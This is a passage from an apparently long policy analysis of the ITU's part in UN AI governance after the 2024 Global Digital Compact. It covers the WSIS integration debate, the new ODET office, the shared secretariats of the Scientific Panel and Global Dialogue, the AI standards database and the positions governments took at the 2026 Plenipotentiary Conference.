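A government could support WSIS without wanting a larger ITU. Some governments wanted to save money or avoid parallel meetings, and neither aim required giving the ITU new authority over AI. The wording in Rev 1, if it came from governments, is the clearest evidence that some of them did want a larger role for the ITU.

Many technical and civil society organizations also defended WSIS, for nearly the opposite reason. They valued its promise to include companies, engineers and civil society, and feared that a Compact negotiated by governments would increase government control over the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, asked the negotiators in its *Global Digital Compact — Zero Draft Matrix* (May 2024) to keep their references to WSIS. It also wanted the Compact to describe the internet as global and interoperable,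 arguing that those words identify a decentralized network "not subject to top-down control".

The ITU was an awkward ally for these groups. Its 2023 submission called cooperation among all stakeholders the cornerstone of an inclusive digital world, but it also quoted its members' Resolution 102, which gives all governments "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". The resolution attributes this principle to WSIS, so both sides could cite WSIS in their favour. A technical organization could therefore want to keep WSIS without wanting the ITU's member states to have more say over the internet.

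The co-facilitators had already addressed some of these concerns. ICANN (2024), which coordinates the internet's domain names, credited the Zero Draft with supporting the Internet Governance Forum, recognizing the technical community as a separate group and leaving out the Digital Cooperation Forum. Dropping that forum also removed a possible rival to the WSIS Forum, although ICANN welcomed the decision for its own reasons.

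The later stages of the talks were harder to defend. On 12 July the co-facilitators sent Rev 3 to governments without publishing it. They used a "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless someone objects by the deadline. The public learned its contents through a leak, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). In *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), organizations that had followed the process for two years complained about the secrecy and the text's human rights language.

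More than ten states, including the United States and Russia, broke the silence, as did the European Union and the G77 group of developing countries. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, reported in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) that Western concerns included proposals for new institutions and processes in the sections on data, AI and follow-up. Such a varied group probably objected for different reasons, so the failure of Rev 3 does not show that most governments opposed the new AI bodies.

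The co-facilitators responded with another round of talks and a stakeholder session on 22 August. The session was the wider community's first chance to comment since the negotiations had closed in July, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). UNGIS used the session to describe its role in coordinating UN digital policy and to propose the 2025 review as the place to connect WSIS with the Compact. The summary on its website does not repeat the April request for a mention in the text.

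Rev 4 followed on 27 August. On a mailing list run by ICANN, Alexander (2024), an internet policy specialist, noted that it relied more on the ITU for connectivity and based the follow-up more firmly on existing mechanisms. These changes were close to what the ITU had asked for in 2023, when it put connectivity first and wanted the Compact to build on WSIS. The draft kept the panel, the dialogue and the proposal for an office.

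Others on the list were less satisfied. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society thought that postponing the contentious questions was the best available compromise. Wolfgang Kleinwächter saw a growing imbalance between the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, which got the "status quo", and the Compact in New York, which got "status quo plus". He regretted that governments would keep control of the 2027 review, and he thought it was still undecided whether the Compact's follow-up would become part of WSIS or the reverse.

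Governments again broke the silence procedure before the 29 August deadline, DENIC reported, though Rev 4 differed only slightly from Rev 3. They adopted the Compact on 22 September after Russia submitted a last-minute amendment to the wider Pact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* committed governments to the scientific panel and the dialogue but left their design to further talks in New York.

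## The ITU's role in carrying out the decisions since September 2024

Governments adopted the Compact without deciding how the UN would carry out its AI provisions, and the ITU immediately offered to help. *Plenary Statement by ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, delivered at the Summit of the Future, says the agency was ready to support the Compact as it had supported WSIS 20 years earlier. The comparison was ambitious because the ITU had been the secretariat of WSIS. Within two years the ITU had joined the secretariat of both new AI mechanisms, but it shares that role with UNESCO and two offices in New York.

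### New work and existing programmes

The ITU's plan for the Compact mostly listed existing work. In an update for the ITU Council on 16 May 2025, ITU (2025) described the Compact's objectives as "directly aligned" with its existing mandates and matched each to its programmes. For closing digital divides, it listed Giga, the EQUALS partnership on the gender digital divide and its management of satellite frequencies. For AI, it listed the Global Symposium for Regulators, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, its cooperation with ISO and IEC, and its own AI standards. All of these predated the Compact. The plan also needed no money beyond the 2024–2025 budget, which suggests it contained little new work.

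The ITU's main new task was coordination. In October 2024 the UN set up a Working Group on Digital Technologies to follow up on the Compact and a related chapter of the Pact for the Future. The ITU co-chairs it with the successor to the Tech Envoy's office, under a steering committee that Guterres chairs. The ITU also helps lead two of the six sub-groups, on digital divides and on AI. The AI sub-group meets jointly with the older Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, so the new structure relies heavily on that group.

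The Working Group on Digital Technologies then produced the Implementation Map governments had requested in the Compact. The map sets out UN programmes, milestones and monitoring up to the 2027 review. The ITU's *Input to the WSIS+20 Zero Draft* describes it as the group's work "under ITU's leadership", which overstates the ITU's role, since the New York office co-chaired the group.

The ITU's next progress report, dated 8 August 2025, again covered both new and continuing work. According to CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation*, the new work included the Implementation Map and a UN AI toolkit for governments, and the continuing work included Giga. The ITU also worked with UNESCO and UNDP to build the new UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable directory of more than 800 UN projects. The agencies had proposed something similar in their 2024 white paper, which recommended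 linking their online services. The hub grew out of the ITU's existing annual report on UN AI activities. The number of projects in that report rose from 406 to 729 in a year, though some of the increase may come from fuller reporting by the agencies.

By March 2026 the secretariat wanted more money for its AI work. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) told the Council that resources had to keep pace with the growth of AI for Good, AI standards and the Global Dialogue. It also described an internal review of more than 100 AI activities to decide whether to expand, maintain or end each one.

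### A small office with a wide brief

The General Assembly decided in December 2024 to create a new office in New York, and in January 2025 Gill's team became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), according to the Internet Governance Project. ODET took over much of the coordinating role that the ITU and UNGIS had hoped to keep in existing bodies.

Guterres had set out the plan in a budget submission. *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* (Komaitis, 2024) reported that the office would advise senior UN leaders on technology, arrange policy discussions, strengthen coordination across the UN and support follow-up to the Compact. It would have about 20 staff, a budget of $6–10 million for 2025 and 2026, and headquarters in New York with a limited presence in Geneva. Guterres regarded its work on emerging technologies as a continuing function, although governments had asked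 how they would renew its mandate.

Komaitis objected that ODET would do much of what the rejected Digital Cooperation Forum was meant to do, and that nobody had explained who would hold it to account. The second objection is fair, because ODET answers to the UN Secretary-General, whereas the head of the ITU answers directly to its member states. But Komaitis wanted to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, and the argument is not a case for giving the job to the ITU.

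ODET's size also limits how far it can displace the agencies. It has 20 staff to follow every part of the Compact, while the ITU's internal review found that over 40 ITU staff help to put together the AI for Good programme. ODET will need agencies to supply expertise and run events, which may explain why it and the ITU ended up sharing so many tasks.

### WSIS and the Compact

Governments still had to decide whether to carry out the Compact through WSIS or to fold WSIS into the Compact. In June 2025 the Internet Governance Project reported that ODET saw WSIS as competition and that agencies in Geneva and Paris feared losing "control" of digital policy to New York. It added that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN commission overseeing WSIS had lobbied member states to insist on integrating the Compact and WSIS.

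The article attributes the claim about ODET to "long-time observers" and names no source for the lobbying either. The general picture is plausible because the ITU argued openly for integration, but the article is weak evidence of what anyone told governments in private. Its author also thought governments had their own reason to want integration, since they did not want to deal with two processes.

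The two sides' public positions were fairly close. Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025) reports that at a session in Geneva on 7 July 2025, Gill pointed out that the Compact already endorsed WSIS and relied on existing forums. Gill also wanted to protect the Compact's more progressive language from renegotiation. This worry was reasonable, since integrating the texts could have given governments a chance to weaken commitments they had just made.

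The UN's Economic and Social Council favoured the Geneva approach. In resolution 2025/18 it recommended that UNGIS write a joint road map to integrate the Compact's commitments "into the World Summit architecture". The ITU is the permanent secretariat of UNGIS and takes turns as its chair and vice-chair, so it would have had a large part in the drafting.

The ITU quoted this recommendation when it commented on the first draft of the 20-year WSIS review (WSIS+20). It proposed changing six paragraphs and adding five. Most of these proposals would have recognized the ITU's own programmes, including Giga, its work on submarine cables and a database of more than 19,000 digital projects that it has kept since 2004. The ITU also wanted governments to encourage voluntary funding for the WSIS Forum. In its only amendment on AI, the ITU named the Inter-Agency Working Group as a suitable channel for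 improving AI training, and did not ask for a new institution or wider authority.

The ITU did well on this point. In December 2025 the General Assembly concluded the review with resolution 80/173. As the ITU told its Council, the resolution assigns the Inter-Agency Working Group to map the UN's capacity-building work on AI and provides for AI fellowships and research programmes. UN officials had created the group, and governments were now assigning it work directly.

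It is less clear that WSIS has absorbed the Compact, which has kept its own working group, Implementation Map and 2027 review. But Guterres attached the map to a WSIS report in July 2025, and the map builds on UNGIS's comparison of the two processes. The agencies are therefore linking the two processes while keeping both. The Internet Governance Project had expected roughly this, but with less integration.

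### The secretariat of the Panel and the Dialogue

The ITU gained more from the talks on the design of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. During the talks, it hosted the co-facilitators in Geneva on 12 February 2025, briefed them on its AI work over breakfast, and arranged for them to meet national missions and UN organizations.

The General Assembly settled the design in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. ITU (2025) reported to the UN's science and technology commission that governments had agreed to hold the first Dialogue alongside AI for Good in Geneva in 2026, and the second in New York in 2027 during a UN forum on science and technology. This restored the mention of AI for Good that the third revision of the Compact had removed, but only for the 2026 meeting.

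The resolution left the choice of secretariat to the Secretary-General. According to the ITU, it asked him to arrange support for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", using capacities from across the UN, including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group. This wording favoured the ITU and UNESCO, which lead that group, but did not assign them the role. The joint secretariat for the Dialogue consists of the ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General (UN, 2026). The ITU describes a similar arrangement for the Panel, with the Executive Office in a supporting role.

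By 2026 the ITU was part of most of the UN's arrangements for coordinating work on AI, but led none of them alone.

| Body | ITU's role | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group on Digital Technologies | Co-chair | ODET |
| Its AI sub-group | Co-leader | ODET and UNESCO |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Joint supporting secretariat | UNESCO |
| Scientific Panel | Member of the joint secretariat | UNESCO and ODET, with support from the Executive Office |
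| Global Dialogue | Member of the joint secretariat and co-coordinator | UNESCO as co-coordinator; ODET and the Executive Office |

The ITU's influence on the Panel is hard to measure. The ITU told its Council that it played "an active role" in selecting the members, but did not explain what this involved. The UN chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly then approved them. The United States voted against, and Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, which Guterres and the heads of the secretariat's organizations attended. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

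The ITU's part in the first Dialogue is better documented. Guterres formally convened the meeting and invited governments, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia in New York chaired it. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the preparations and consulted other UN agencies through the Inter-Agency Working Group. The ITU published Bogdan-Martin's speech at the opening, in which she said the two agencies had "proudly coordinated" the joint secretariat.

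The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, in the same week as the WSIS Forum and the AI for Good summit, which began on 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The main themes included unequal access to AI, infrastructure and skills, human rights, and the protection of children.

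The shared week probably helped attendance, since many ministers and companies come to Geneva for the ITU's events anyway. It also made the ITU's meetings harder to distinguish from the UN's. The ITU had held its own AI Governance Dialogue on 10 July 2025, co-chaired by a telecommunications regulator from the United Arab Emirates and France's AI envoy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offered the co-chairs' summary as "a valuable input" for the UN Dialogue. But governments had given the UN meeting its mandate through the General Assembly, and its chairs were independent of the ITU.

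The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of the ITU's position because AI for Good won't be held nearby, so the ITU will have to rely on its place in the secretariat.

### What became of the AI standards exchange

The Advisory Body wanted standards bodies to keep a common register, debate their work with others and look for gaps. The standards bodies have made the most progress on the register.

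On 11 July 2025 the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at AI for Good. Users could search more than 700 standards and technical reports by keyword or filter them by industry, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The database also tracks standards in development. By March 2026 it listed over 800 documents, and Onoe's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) named seven contributing organizations. They now include the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the European body ETSI.

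The database does most of what the Advisory Body wanted from a register of standards. It does less about the lack of agreed definitions, because a searchable list can show that two standards define a word differently but cannot settle which definition to use. Bilel Jamoussi, the ITU official who presented the database, described its main components as standards, news, networking and, later, training. He did not mention a common glossary.

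The standards bodies have also held the debates that the Advisory Body proposed. The first International AI Standards Summit took place in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside the ITU's main standards conference. The second, in Seoul on 2–3 December 2025, drew over 300 participants from 65 countries. The ITU, ISO and IEC issued the Seoul Statement there. The ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* lists the four commitments they made: to take account of AI's social effects in their standards, to improve their understanding of human rights, to include more kinds of participants and to work with companies on training.

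The first three commitments respond fairly directly to the Advisory Body's criticisms, though none includes a deadline or a measure of success. The database also lacks the wider leadership that the Advisory Body wanted for the exchange. At the launch, Jamoussi described a steering committee of standards organizations. Other organizations can speak at the summits, but this gives them little say over how the database develops.

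Finding gaps in AI standards is the least developed task. An ITU study group keeps a road map of published and planned AI standards from several organizations, and a joint project on detecting deepfakes has produced two papers on what standards could do. These are useful for particular subjects, but the ITU's 2026 report to its Council mentions no joint assessment of which AI standards are missing or overlap.

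Gill raised this problem at the launch. The number of standards confused governments and companies, and Gill wanted regular meetings to discuss how well standards worked and to reduce overlap. Gill also thought the usual process for writing standards was too slow for AI. The database can help with the confusion, but it does not make anyone write standards faster or withdraw duplicates.

The ITU's own totals are a poor measure of progress here. It counted over 470 AI standards by late 2025, but that figure includes unfinished ones, and in the ITU's 2026 report the figure also covers "related publications". Adding more standards could even make the overlap worse.

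### What governments want from the ITU

Outside the Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU members had already approved more AI work. Their standards conference adopted Resolution 101 on AI in 2024, and their development conference adopted Resolution 91 in Baku in November 2025. The secretariat also cites UN resolutions as a basis for its programme. Its 2026 report on Resolution 214 included its work for the Panel and the Dialogue, and a course in which officials draft five-year AI governance plans. This is a broad reading of a resolution about AI and telecommunications, and the United States sought to rule it out.

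According to Rutkowski's article for CircleID, the American proposal to the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference would have barred the ITU from governance, regulation and ethics work, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214, and removed references to shared concerns. If adopted, the ban could have made it difficult for the ITU to remain in the Dialogue's secretariat, because the General Assembly cannot change the ITU's mandate.

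The proposal fits the Trump administration's wider policy. In New Delhi in 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. The United States objects to UN bodies making AI policy, but it has not opposed the ITU as a whole, and the agency's Secretary-General is an American.

China has put more effort into the ITU's technical work. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, while their Chinese counterparts had "organized themselves", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. China has also sought a role for the ITU in AI safety. APT's *New Res (AI)* records a joint proposal from Asia-Pacific countries for an ITU resolution on standards for safe and trustworthy AI in telecommunications. A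 Chinese delegate led the work, helped by delegates from India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposal is limited to telecommunications, which keeps it close to the ITU's existing mandate.

The EU's position concerns WSIS more than an ITU mandate on AI. At the July 2025 session in Geneva, Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission proposed that the agencies responsible for WSIS action lines write road maps that include the Compact's principles and present them at the WSIS Forum. The ITU would benefit as one of those agencies and as the forum's host. On AI, the wider European group CEPT submitted its own changes to Resolution 214, which Rutkowski considered modest.

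Many developing countries use the ITU's training and want more of it, though developing countries as a group have no single position. African and Arab states each proposed modest changes to Resolution 214, and India and Viet Nam submitted another proposal with China. *India likely to host ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2030* reports that India also promised a voluntary contribution in May 2026 to help carry out ITU standards resolutions, including those on AI. India was seeking ITU posts at the time, which gave it another reason to contribute.

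The conference met in Doha and ended on 27 November 2026. Delegates from 179 member states attended and 158 states signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Governments made AI standards for security and interoperability one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years, along with technical training in developing countries. Hardly anyone disputes this part of the ITU's AI work. The provisional Final Acts, which would show whether any of the American restrictions survived, are open only to authorized ITU users.
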